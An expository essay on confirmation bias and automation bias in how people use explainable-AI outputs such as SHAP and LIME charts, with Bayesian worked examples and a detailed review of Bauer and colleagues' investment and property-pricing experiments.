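# Confirmation bias in how people use explainable AI

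## What confirmation bias is and how AI systems explain their outputs

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for explaining why an AI system gave a certain output. An explanation is a kind of evidence, so confirmation bias can affect how people use it. People may accept an AI system's output more readily, and feel surer of it, when the output or its explanation agrees with what they already thought.

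A loan officer at a bank might see an applicant's file with a prediction (high risk of default) and a bar chart of the factors behind it: existing debts, income, and three job changes in two years. She has always believed that people who change jobs often are bad risks, and the longest bar is the one for job changes. She turns the loan down and feels surer about it than she did about the last one. The chart may have given her good reason to, or she may have focused on the one bar that matched her belief and hardly looked at the rest. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) imagine a loan officer whose system relies heavily on how applicants charge their smartphones, a factor he held no view on beforehand. They suggest that he may come to judge people by it outside the bank as well.

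The usual reference for the term is *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological literature. It defines the bias as "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs", and extends this to expectations and to any hypothesis a person is testing. People with the bias usually think they are weighing the evidence fairly, unlike a prosecutor who deliberately collects only evidence of guilt. The bias also appears when people test ideas they have no stake in.

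The best-known puzzle in psychological research on confirmation bias tests for biased search. Wason (1960) showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only triplets that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. If the true rule is "any numbers in increasing order", every such test gets a yes, and people keep their wrong guess. Wetherick (1962) objected that a triplet does not reveal why someone chose it. A person who proposes 3, 5, 7 may want to confirm "numbers that go up by two" or to rule out "even numbers". The same problem arises with AI, because without a record of what a user believed beforehand, an observer cannot tell whether she accepted an output because it confirmed her belief. In XAI, biased search would mean looking only at the parts of an explanation that support what the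 user already believes. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) describes a user who studies the supporting reasons for a recommendation she already favoured and skips the caveats, but it is a position paper and offers no measurements.

Biased interpretation can occur even when everyone sees the same evidence. Darley and Gross (1983) showed two groups the same video of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthy background rated her performance above her grade level, and the group that believed she was poor rated it below. Biased memory occurs later, when people recall the evidence. In experiments that Kuhn published in 1989, participants tended to recall evidence as fitting their theory better than it had. Our loan officer could show all three biases: she could read only the bar for job changes, take a short bar as proof that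 job changes matter, or remember the past month's charts as featuring job changes more often than they did.

### Automation bias and first impressions

A user can follow an AI system for reasons unrelated to her earlier beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Here the user follows the output because it comes from a machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this bias by asking 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Experts who had been right alone gave up the right answer for a wrong AI estimate at a rate of about 7 per cent. This measure separates automation bias from confirmation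 bias, which would have led the experts to keep their original answers.

Many studies do not record people's own judgement before showing them the AI's output, which makes it hard to tell confirmation bias from automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. So large a fall suggests automation bias, but the percentages alone do not rule out that some readers already leaned towards the wrong category and took the suggestion as support. The setting also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports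 automation bias in nine XAI studies but not in four others, all of which gave domain experts tasks that fitted their jobs. Some apparent automation bias may be inattention among paid online participants who have nothing at stake.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, which in work with AI is often a first impression of the system. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues had 110 students use a video-recognition tool to check whether cooks were following a set of kitchen rules. Students who began with rules the tool handled well made more errors than those who began with rules it handled badly, and explanations made no significant difference to the number of errors. The effect may be weaker in other settings. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani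 and colleagues ran two larger experiments, with 713 people in all, who confirmed or moved a box that a classifier had supposedly drawn around a blurred face. The order of good and bad boxes had a small effect on agreement with the classifier within one session, and none between sessions.

For confirmation bias, a prior belief is what the user thought about the case or the task before seeing the AI's output. The students in the kitchen task, by contrast, formed their impression of the tool while using it. The distinction is not sharp. Nickerson treats the influence of early information as closely related to confirmation bias, because people form an opinion early and then interpret what follows in its favour.

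### How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction

The loan officer's bar chart is a feature-based explanation. A feature is an input to the AI system, such as income or location, and the explanation lists how much each feature raised or lowered this particular prediction. The two most widely used methods are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Both treat the AI system as a black box, which means they need its inputs and outputs but not access to its internal workings.

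The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains the idea behind SHAP with the price of a flat. A model predicts €300,000 for a flat of 50 square metres near a park, in a building that bans cats. The average prediction over all flats is €310,000, so the explanation has to account for a difference of minus €10,000. The park contributes plus €30,000, the area plus €10,000 and the cat ban minus €50,000. (The chapter's fourth feature, the floor, contributes nothing.) The sum comes out exactly:

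€310,000 + €30,000 + €10,000 − €50,000 = €300,000

The contributions come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the average prediction, the best available when nothing is known about the flat. The features are then revealed one at a time, and each one's contribution is how far it moves the prediction, averaged over all possible orders because the order can affect the size of the step. For example, if the cat ban takes €40,000 off the prediction when it comes before the area and €60,000 when it comes after, its Shapley value is minus €50,000, because the area comes first in half of the orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to machine-learning models in general. They proved that only one additive division meets three conditions: the contributions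 add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. With many features there are too many combinations to try, so in practice SHAP estimates the averages from a sample.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another method, LIME, which approximates the model near a single case. For the flat, LIME would generate many altered versions, some without the park, some with cats allowed, some larger or smaller, and obtain the model's price for each. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to those prices, counting the versions most like the real flat more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum should track the model closely near this flat but use few enough features for a person to read, so the method trades accuracy against simplicity. An explanation that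 uses few features is called sparse. LIME limits their number, whereas a full set of Shapley values covers every feature. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses that LIME's explanations are also uncertain because they are based on random samples. Users will rarely notice any of this. The two methods can give slightly different numbers for the same flat, but the charts mean much the same thing to someone who does not know the mathematics.

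Neither method shows that a factor causes the outcome in the world. The minus €50,000 describes how the model uses the cat ban, and the model has learned from correlations. Perhaps buildings that ban cats are cheaper for some other reason, and lifting the ban would change nothing. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn about this in an article in SHAP's documentation, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated a company whose customers were more likely to renew a subscription the more software faults they reported, because heavy users who needed the product both met more faults and renewed more often. Reporting a fault had no effect on renewal, and encountering one slightly reduced it. SHAP still showed a positive contribution for reported faults, which was correct because the model had learned that pattern. The loan officer probably believes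 that job changes predict default for a causal reason, namely that unsteady people lose their income and stop paying. A long bar for job changes may seem to support that belief, but it is at most evidence of a correlation.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it describes what the model computed. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for explanations to be locally faithful, meaning that they must match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. Lundberg and Lee also counted better agreement with human intuition, which is a form of plausibility, among the merits of their methods.

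Designers of these methods expect users to bring their prior knowledge to the explanation, and sometimes this works well. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on test data. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Readers could tell that the program would fail on other texts because they correctly believed that these words have no bearing on religion. If the loan officer is wrong about job changes, the same check will mislead her. She will find a poor model sensible because it relies on them and may reject a better one that ignores them, even when both explanations are perfectly faithful.

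### What studies measure

Writers on the subject often conflate whether people accept the output, how confident they feel in the decision, and whether they change their beliefs about the world. These three outcomes need to be measured separately.

Accepting the output in the final decision is reliance, and accepting it when it is wrong is over-reliance. For decisions that take the form of a number, a common measure is the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues set out as follows:

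weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the loan officer first puts the risk of default at 10 per cent, sees a prediction of 20 per cent and settles on 14, the weight is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it fully. When her first estimate equals the AI's, which is just where confirmation bias would be at work, the measure is undefined because the formula divides by zero. She can't move any closer to the AI's estimate, so any effect of the agreement has to show up in something else, most obviously her confidence.

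Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. At the end of the kitchen task, Nourani and colleagues asked participants to predict what the tool would output for new images. Participants who had seen explanations and those who had not were both right about 60 per cent of the time, but those who had seen explanations were more confident in their answers. People can also follow an AI's output without changing their own judgement. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When trainees identified the right diagnostic category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4 per cent of cases.

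A person's beliefs about which factors lead to which outcomes make up what psychologists call a mental model. Changes to this model can last after the person stops using the AI system, and researchers can detect them only by asking about the factors themselves, as Bauer and colleagues did in their experiments.

A prior belief can match the system's prediction or its explanation. The loan officer has an expectation about this applicant and a general view about job changes. A prediction alone lets her check the expectation, but she needs an explanation to compare her reasoning with the system's. An explanation matches her belief if it cites the factor or the direction of effect she already believed in. If she expects the applicant to default, the system may also predict default but attribute it to debts, with a bar near zero for job changes, in which case the prediction matches her belief but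 the explanation conflicts with it. Or the system may predict repayment, which she did not expect, but give a matching explanation, in which the bar for job changes points towards default and a larger bar for income outweighs it. An experiment that records only her initial judgement of the applicant tests for the effect of a matching prediction. To test for the effect of a matching explanation, researchers have to find out beforehand what she believes about the factors, and hold the prediction fixed while varying the explanation.

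## Theory: when trusting agreement is reasonable and when it is a bias

Suppose an experiment holds the prediction fixed, varies the explanation, and finds that people give more weight to explanations that match their beliefs. Whether they are making a mistake depends on how they ought to have reasoned. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

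odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. A person who is 80 per cent sure has odds of 4 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if she is right raises her odds to 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. Her starting odds do not appear in the likelihood ratio, so if she knows how reliable the source is, she should give an explanation no extra weight for agreeing with her. But users of AI systems often don't know how reliable the source is, and without that they can't work out the ratio.

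### A worked example

An estate agent is 80 per cent sure that a lift raises the price of a flat in her town. Her firm gives her an AI system with feature-based explanations. It may be a good system, whose bars point the right way 90 per cent of the time, or a useless one, whose bars point the right way 50 per cent of the time. She thinks the two equally likely. (A bar describes the model, so "right" here means that the bar also points the way the market goes.)

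A good system will agree with her about lifts if both are right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or if both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. That makes 74 per cent, against 50 per cent for a useless system. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the system is good:

chance that it is good, after agreement = 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60 per cent

chance that it is good, after disagreement = 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34 per cent

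Her belief about lifts changes too. Before she looks, she expects the bar to be right 70 per cent of the time, the average of 90 and 50. An upward bar has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, which raises her odds from 4 (80 per cent) to about 9.3 (90 per cent). A downward bar has the inverse ratio, which lowers them to about 1.7 (63 per cent). Both changes are 0.85 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, on which Bayes' rule becomes simple addition). The fall is 17 percentage points and the rise only 10 because the same change in log-odds moves a percentage less when it is closer to 100.

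| | Before | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is good | 50% | 60% | 34% |
| Belief that a lift raises the price | 80% | 90% | 63% |
| Expected accuracy of the next bar | 70% | 74% | 64% |

The last row matters most for research on confirmation bias. Suppose the next bar concerns something on which she has no opinion, such as whether a north-facing living room lowers the price. Her confidence that it does should rise from 50 to 74 per cent if the system agreed with her about lifts, but only to 64 per cent if it disagreed. An observer would see her trusting the system more because it had agreed with her, but her reasoning would be correct.

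She has no reason to favour the first bar in this way when it is considered alone, because the two steps are equal. Bauer and colleagues rely on this when they write that a Bayesian would not weight explanations by their fit with prior beliefs. The steps are equal only if the system is as accurate about features that raise the price as about those that do not, and her opinion of the system is independent of her opinion of lifts.

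How much she can learn from agreement also depends on how sure she was. If she had been 60 per cent sure, agreement would have raised the probability that the system was good to only 54 per cent, and if she had been guessing, it would not have changed the probability at all. The calculation assumes that her confidence is accurate. If she is 80 per cent sure of things that are true half the time, she will learn to trust the wrong systems.

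### Agreement as a cue when feedback is missing

People do treat a model's agreement with them as a sign that it is accurate. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online participants to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. In the first 20 cases, which most people feel confident about, the model agreed with the majority view 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants never learned which answers were correct. All groups then saw the same predictions on ten cases where people tend to be unsure. Those who had seen more agreement followed the model more often on these cases and rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable.

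All three versions of the model were right on exactly 70 per cent of the first 20 cases, so agreement did not indicate accuracy, but participants could not have known this. Most people were confidently wrong on six of the cases. The version that always agreed with the majority was wrong on the same six, while the version that agreed least was right on all of them. The version that agreed least was therefore more useful to these participants, but they relied on it less.

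In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases (50 or 80 per cent) before they moved on to the later ones. Past agreement then had no significant effect on reliance, as Bayes' rule requires once the accuracy of a source is known. With the more accurate model, reliance seemed to fall slightly as agreement rose, though the difference could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a model that turned out to be accurate began to doubt themselves. In the third experiment, disagreements on cases people felt confident about reduced their reliance only if they had also felt confident about the cases where they agreed with the model.

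Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, looked at agreement on hard cases instead. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and on ten hard cases the algorithm matched a participant's prediction nine times, five times or once. How often it agreed had little effect on how much participants relied on it later. The worked example suggests a reason. Participants were right on only 45 per cent of the hard cases, and agreement with a guess is almost no evidence of an algorithm's quality. But they rated their confidence at 3.5 out of 5 on hard cases, against 3.9 on easy ones, so they did not feel that they were guessing. Another reason may be that the instructions had already described the algorithm as well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often rearrests happened.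 More agreement made participants more confident in their predictions, but only if they had received no feedback on outcomes.

People do not seem to handle evidence about an AI system as Bayes' rule prescribes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback relied on poor assistants as much as on good ones, although some of their ratings reflected the difference. Even with feedback, participants who rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials.

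### What would still be a bias

Many responses to agreement and disagreement are still errors under Bayes' rule. If the estate agent knows from a long record that the bars are right 70 per cent of the time, she should move to 90 per cent when one agrees with her and to 63 per cent when one disagrees, and her opinion of the system should not change. If she moves to 90 per cent on agreement but only to 75 per cent on disagreement, she is giving the disagreement too little weight, even though she knows how accurate the system is.

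A subtler mistake is to count one agreement twice. The upward bar has raised her confidence to 90 per cent and improved her opinion of the system. She might then decide that such a good system should be believed about lifts, and update on the same bar again using the system's new expected accuracy of 74 per cent. That would raise her confidence to 96 per cent without any new evidence.

She could also mistake the system's agreement for independent evidence. The system may have learned from past valuations by agents with her training and habits. In the extreme case, it reproduces whatever she would have said. It would then agree with her whether or not lifts raise prices, so the likelihood ratio would be one and she should stay at 80 per cent. Lu and Yin warn that people who are unaware of their own biases may over-rely on models that share those biases and neglect models that could correct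 them.

In all of these cases she reads the bar correctly. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who sometimes misreads the evidence. She is choosing between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong. Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she misreads a fixed share of the conflicting signals as supporting it. She is unaware of this and applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals she thinks she saw.

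Suppose 60 per cent of an AI system's explanations support the true hypothesis, but the agent believes the false one and misreads a third of the explanations that conflict with her belief as supporting it. Out of 100 explanations, 40 will support her belief and 60 will conflict with it. She misreads 20 of those 60, so she counts 60 in favour and 40 against. An unbiased person with a true belief would reach the same tally, so she cannot detect her bias from her own count. More explanations will tend to make her surer, and Rabin and Schrag show that such a person can become nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

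They also show that the hypothesis she favours may be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose, with the same rates, that she began with no opinion, then counted four supporting explanations followed by three conflicting ones. She would put the chance that the hypothesis is right at 60 per cent. Someone who knew about her bias would put it at about 45 per cent, because the three conflicting explanations must really do conflict with the hypothesis, while she may have misread some of the four supporting ones.

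### When the same evidence drives people apart

Psychologists long took belief polarisation, in which two people with opposing beliefs see the same evidence and both become surer, as proof of such misreading. In the classic experiment, by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and came away holding that view more strongly. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought it fair to be more sceptical of a surprising study. They condemned using evidence already filtered by a belief to strengthen that same belief, which comes close to counting an agreement twice.

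Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, answered that a perfect Bayesian can do both, but only if a third factor affects what the evidence means. In one of their models, people assume that studies usually find the truth when the expert consensus is correct, but come out either way when it is wrong, because researchers are biased towards the consensus. A supporter is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters crime and believes that most experts disagree with her. Two conflicting studies are more likely if the consensus is wrong, so they count against the experts and in her favour. With the model's numbers, her confidence rises from 80 to about 88 per cent. An opponent who believes that the experts disagree with him moves just as far in the opposite direction. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the original participants reasoned this way, only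 that the results cannot rule it out. When they generated models of this general kind at random, between 5 and 12 per cent of the trials produced polarisation.

Jern and colleagues then ran an experiment that fixed the background assumptions by giving 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes. Participants also saw two test results that could not both be right. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to the rarest disease in the less likely class. The second result was probably a false alarm, so people should have become more confident in the likelier class. In another condition, the results should have made them less confident. The researchers also asked some participants which test was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43 per cent became more confident when they should have, compared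 with 22 per cent in a control group, and 63 per cent became less confident when they should have, compared with 39 per cent. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems right given how many people changed their confidence in the wrong direction or not at all.

*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 314 people and measured both the direction and the size of their belief changes. The proportions again shifted as predicted. But in the condition that called for greater certainty, the average change was no larger than in the control group, and people polarised less than an ideal reasoner would have.

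*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) argues that background beliefs of the kind Jern and colleagues describe cannot make predictable polarisation rational under standard Bayesian assumptions. Those assumptions require your present opinion to equal your best estimate of your future rational opinion. The estate agent meets this requirement. She gives an upward bar a 62 per cent chance and a downward bar a 38 per cent chance, and the average of the resulting beliefs, weighted by those chances, is her present 80 per cent. If she could predict that a month of explanations would leave her surer about lifts, she ought to be surer already. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and holds that predictable polarisation can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious.

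This debate shows how hard it is for studies of AI explanations to prove bias. Two users who draw opposite conclusions from the same bar chart may just have different assumptions about the system, and a researcher would have to ask them what those are. Jern and colleagues identify behaviour that no background assumption can justify, which they call "inevitable belief reinforcement". Their example is a gambler who grows more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. A user would be doing the same if their belief about job changes grew stronger whether the bar was long, short or pointing the wrong way.

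### Psychological accounts

When people fall short of the benchmark, one of several explanations psychologists offer is that they are protecting their self-esteem. An experienced valuer may feel that a conflicting bar calls her competence into question, and it hurts less to decide that the system is poor. This is a form of motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes influence her conclusions. Gelpí and colleagues tested for motivated reasoning in a second experiment, with 1,206 people, by giving half of them a reason to dislike one answer: their taxes would rise by 5 per cent if it was true. These participants saw the matter as more relevant to them, but the tax rise had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs after the test results. This is a weak test of the self-esteem explanation, because an imaginary tax rise doesn't threaten a person's professional pride.

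A related explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Batson (1975) gave committed Christians a story in which church leaders had covered up evidence against the divinity of Jesus, and their faith grew stronger. He suggested that they had overcompensated in defending themselves against a threat. Jern and colleagues offer a less emotional explanation, in which believers who expect their faith to be attacked would take the story as a sign that they are right. We can't tell from the change in belief alone which explanation is correct.

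Bauer and colleagues favour an account based on effort as well as discomfort. They draw on Vandenbosch and Higgins (1996), who distinguish maintaining a mental model from building one. The loan officer can maintain her model by fitting a new explanation into what she already believes about job changes, whereas building a new one means working out what predicts default if job changes do not, which takes more thought and causes more distress. Agreement may also save people the effort of checking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI system's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

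Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* that an explanation listing only a few factors makes any conflict with a user's prior belief conspicuous. The user dwells on the disputed factor, which is mentally taxing, and neglects other information she would otherwise have used. On this view, a conflicting explanation can worsen her decision even when she does not dismiss the explanation.

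The results of Gelpí and colleagues fit limited effort better than motivated reasoning. A model restricted to two possibilities at a time best matched their participants, and adding a preference for convenient answers made the fit worse. But both the model and the participants tended to update too little, whether the evidence supported or contradicted a belief. Limited effort can explain why the loan officer keeps her belief when a bar contradicts it, but it explains less well why she would become much surer when a bar agrees.

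## Experiments that measure beliefs before and after an explanation

Bauer and colleagues ran two experiments that measured people's beliefs about the factors before and after they saw an AI system's explanations. In the first, lay people decided whether to invest money with strangers, and the researchers inferred their beliefs from their choices. In the second, property professionals stated their beliefs in euros. Participants in both experiments received no feedback on results along the way, so they could not check the explanations against what happened.

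### Study 1: investing with strangers

The 607 participants in the first study, all online volunteers, played an investment game. The investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or hand them to a borrower. The investor ends up with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. An investor who cares only about average earnings should therefore invest whenever repayment is more likely than not. The borrowers were 50 real people who had committed to repaying or not in an earlier study at a German university. Participants saw ten facts about each borrower: scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, competitiveness and patience, plus gender, whether the person had younger siblings, and whether they had older ones.

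Everyone first made ten decisions unaided. The next 20 decisions were about new borrowers, and an AI system predicted whether each one would repay. About half of the participants (306) saw only the prediction. The other 301 also saw a LIME chart, in which green bars marked traits that counted towards repayment and red bars marked traits that counted against it. Finally, everyone decided on the first ten borrowers again without help, although the researchers did not point out that these were the same borrowers.

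The researchers then estimated how much weight participants gave to each trait. A weight of 0.085 for agreeableness means that participants were 8.5 percentage points more likely to invest when a borrower's agreeableness was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores). The online appendix by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz gives these weights for the group that saw explanations:

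| Trait | Before | With explanations | Afterwards | Lasting change, compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.078 | −0.023 (not significant) |
| Competitiveness | −0.035 | −0.096 | −0.087 | −0.048 |
| Patience | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.059 | +0.036 |
| Openness | 0.029 | 0.013 | −0.001 | −0.031 |

At the start, participants relied most on agreeableness. The AI system gave it hardly any weight, so its bars in the explanations were short. Competitiveness had the longest bars and counted against a borrower, while patience had fairly long bars and counted in the borrower's favour. Participants already judged both traits in the same direction, but less strongly than the AI system did. The explanations therefore matched their beliefs about competitiveness and patience but conflicted with their belief about agreeableness.

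While the charts were on the screen, participants almost entirely stopped relying on agreeableness. Part of this came from having a prediction, since the group without charts also paid less attention to the traits. Bauer and colleagues attribute a fall of 44.7 per cent of the original weight to the explanations themselves. After the charts were removed, the weight on agreeableness returned almost to its starting level, but the weight on competitiveness stayed 148.6 per cent above its starting level and the weight on patience 59.4 per cent above. Predictions without explanations had little lasting effect on any trait. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people kept what confirmed their beliefs and went back to the belief that the explanations had contradicted.

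Participants' choices of which traits to see also support this. Just before and just after the 20 rounds with the AI system, they picked three traits they wanted to see for one extra borrower. Among those who saw explanations, the share picking competitiveness rose from 56.5 to 74.1 per cent, while the share picking agreeableness did not change significantly.

### Other ways to read Study 1

The case for confirmation bias in Study 1 depends on agreeableness, because a person should raise the weight on competitiveness and patience on learning that both matter more than she thought. The failure to learn that agreeableness matters less is what suggests bias, and the evidence for it is a change too small to be statistically significant. The estimate is a lasting fall of 0.023 with a standard error of 0.016. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to throw an estimate off, and researchers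 usually want an effect of about two standard errors before they believe it. The true change could be zero, or it could be a fall of 0.05, which would be as large as the change for competitiveness.

Participants did abandon other beliefs that the explanations contradicted. The bars for openness were as short as those for agreeableness, and people stopped using openness and did not go back to it. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this was a side effect of limited attention, with participants concentrating on the few traits that they thought most important or that the system weighted most heavily. Limited attention does not easily explain the result for conscientiousness, which was one of those few. According to their 2021 working paper, 58.1 per cent of the explanation group picked it as one of their three traits beforehand. Its bars were also short, and only 42.9 per cent picked it afterwards.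 The published article leaves conscientiousness out of its interpretation because only one of the two groups had given it significant weight in the first ten decisions, although a similar share of those outside the explanation group (54.9 per cent) had also picked it beforehand.

According to the working paper, people resist changing a belief only when they hold it strongly. If that is right, the participants who ranked agreeableness as the most important trait should have been the ones who held on to their belief about it. They made up 43.2 per cent of the sample, while 17.9 per cent ranked conscientiousness first. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between those who ranked agreeableness first and everyone else.

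The length of the bars may matter more than whether they matched participants' beliefs. A long red bar is easier to remember than a short one, and in this experiment the matching explanations had long bars and the conflicting ones had short bars. Gender helps to separate the two possibilities because its bars were as long as those for patience, but participants in the explanation group had given it no significant weight at first, so there was little belief to confirm. The share of people picking gender rose from 10.6 to 20.6 per cent. The working paper suggests instead that people may have thought it improper to judge borrowers by gender until the system seemed to permit it. The published article sets gender aside for the same reason as conscientiousness.

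The working paper also divided participants by how accurate they thought the system was. Only those who put its accuracy at 75 per cent or more showed lasting changes for competitiveness and patience, which is sensible, since people have no reason to learn from a system they consider inaccurate. Bauer and colleagues add that even these participants did not adjust their view of agreeableness. But compared with trusting participants who saw no explanations, their weight on agreeableness fell by 0.048 and their weight on patience rose by 0.042. The two changes are similar in size and uncertainty. One just meets the loosest conventional threshold for significance and the other just misses it, which is a weak basis for concluding that participants accepted what the explanations showed about patience but rejected what they showed about agreeableness.

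### How the explanations made decisions worse

Both groups began by making the more profitable choice about 60 per cent of the time. With the system's help, those who saw only predictions improved to 63.1 per cent, while those who also saw explanations fell to 57.5 per cent. In the last ten decisions, which both groups made without the system, the figures were 62.7 and 56.5 per cent respectively. The system itself was right in 69.3 per cent of cases, so always following it would have beaten both groups' averages.

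Most of the damage during the aided rounds came from very competitive borrowers, whose charts had the longest red bars. When the system predicted that such a borrower would repay despite the red bar, people who saw the chart refused to invest in 46.5 per cent of cases, compared with 21.2 per cent for people who saw only the prediction. Nearly all of these predictions must have been correct, because the shares of profitable choices (53.5 per cent with the chart and 78.9 per cent without) almost exactly match the shares of cases in which people followed the system. With other borrowers, the two groups overruled favourable predictions at similar rates, 23 per cent with the chart and 19.4 per cent without.

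These participants did something like counting the same evidence twice. The prediction already takes the red bar into account, so if the system predicts repayment, a user who marks the borrower down for being competitive is repeating a deduction the system has already made. An explanation that matches people's beliefs can therefore lead them away from an AI system's output as well as towards it. Overall, participants who saw explanations overruled the system in 27.8 per cent of cases, compared with 22.6 per cent for those who did not, even though both groups estimated its accuracy at about 71 per cent. In 2021 Bauer and colleagues welcomed the increase in overruling as a way to reduce automation bias, but in this experiment the people who deferred to the system more earned more.

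Participants were wary of very competitive borrowers from the start: they invested with 56.3 per cent of them and 69.5 per cent of the rest. In the final round, participants who had seen explanations invested with only 44.7 per cent of the very competitive borrowers, compared with 54.7 per cent among those who had not. But these borrowers repaid almost as often as the others (77.4 against 79.8 per cent). Bauer and colleagues describe this pattern as the strengthening of an inaccurate preconception.

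That description may be too harsh on the participants and on the system. Of the 50 borrowers, 19 (38 per cent) were very competitive. The system had been trained on more than a thousand others to count competitiveness against a borrower, and the bars may have been right about borrowers in general but wrong about these by chance. Competitiveness also does not account for the whole loss after the explanations were removed. In the final round, the explanation group did worse with the other borrowers too, choosing profitably in 59.5 per cent of cases against 62.8 per cent.

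### Study 2: asking property experts for their beliefs

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Bauer and colleagues invited about 6,000 members of the German property industry through a trade association, and 153 took part. The participants, who had worked in the industry for an average of 13.8 years, estimated the asking price per square metre of real flats. The flats differed in only three attributes: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and whether the district's share of Green party voters was below, at or above the city's average.

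For each of four flats, the experts used sliders to state how many euros each attribute added to or took off an average price of €9,600 per square metre. The sliders ran from minus €2,500 to plus €2,500. The experts also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They then priced eight other flats, either alone, with an AI system's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Finally, they repeated the slider task for the original four flats.

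Experts who had seen SHAP values changed their estimates of how much each feature contributes to a flat's price by €299 on average. The change was €166 for those who had worked alone and €165 for those who had seen only predictions, so more than half of the €299 is drift that appears whenever people answer the same question twice. The rest is the effect of the explanations, which led even experienced professionals to revise their views about what makes a flat expensive.

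### The belief-weighting equation

To measure how far beliefs moved towards the explanations, Bauer and colleagues used a rule from DeGroot (1974), which treats a person's later belief as a weighted mix:

later belief = a × prior belief + (1 − a) × explanation

The number a measures how firmly someone keeps her earlier belief. Suppose she believed a balcony adds €200, and the SHAP value is €600. If a is 1, she stays at €200, and if it is 0, she adopts the €600. If it is 0.75, she moves a quarter of the way to the SHAP value, to €300.

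Bauer and colleagues estimated the two weights by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict the later beliefs. The weights did not have to add up to one. For experts who saw no explanations, the weight on the prior belief was 0.78 and the weight on the SHAP value was 0.03, close to the zero expected for a number they never saw. For experts who saw the SHAP values, the weights were 0.54 and 0.28. On average, an explanation moved beliefs about a quarter of the way towards it.

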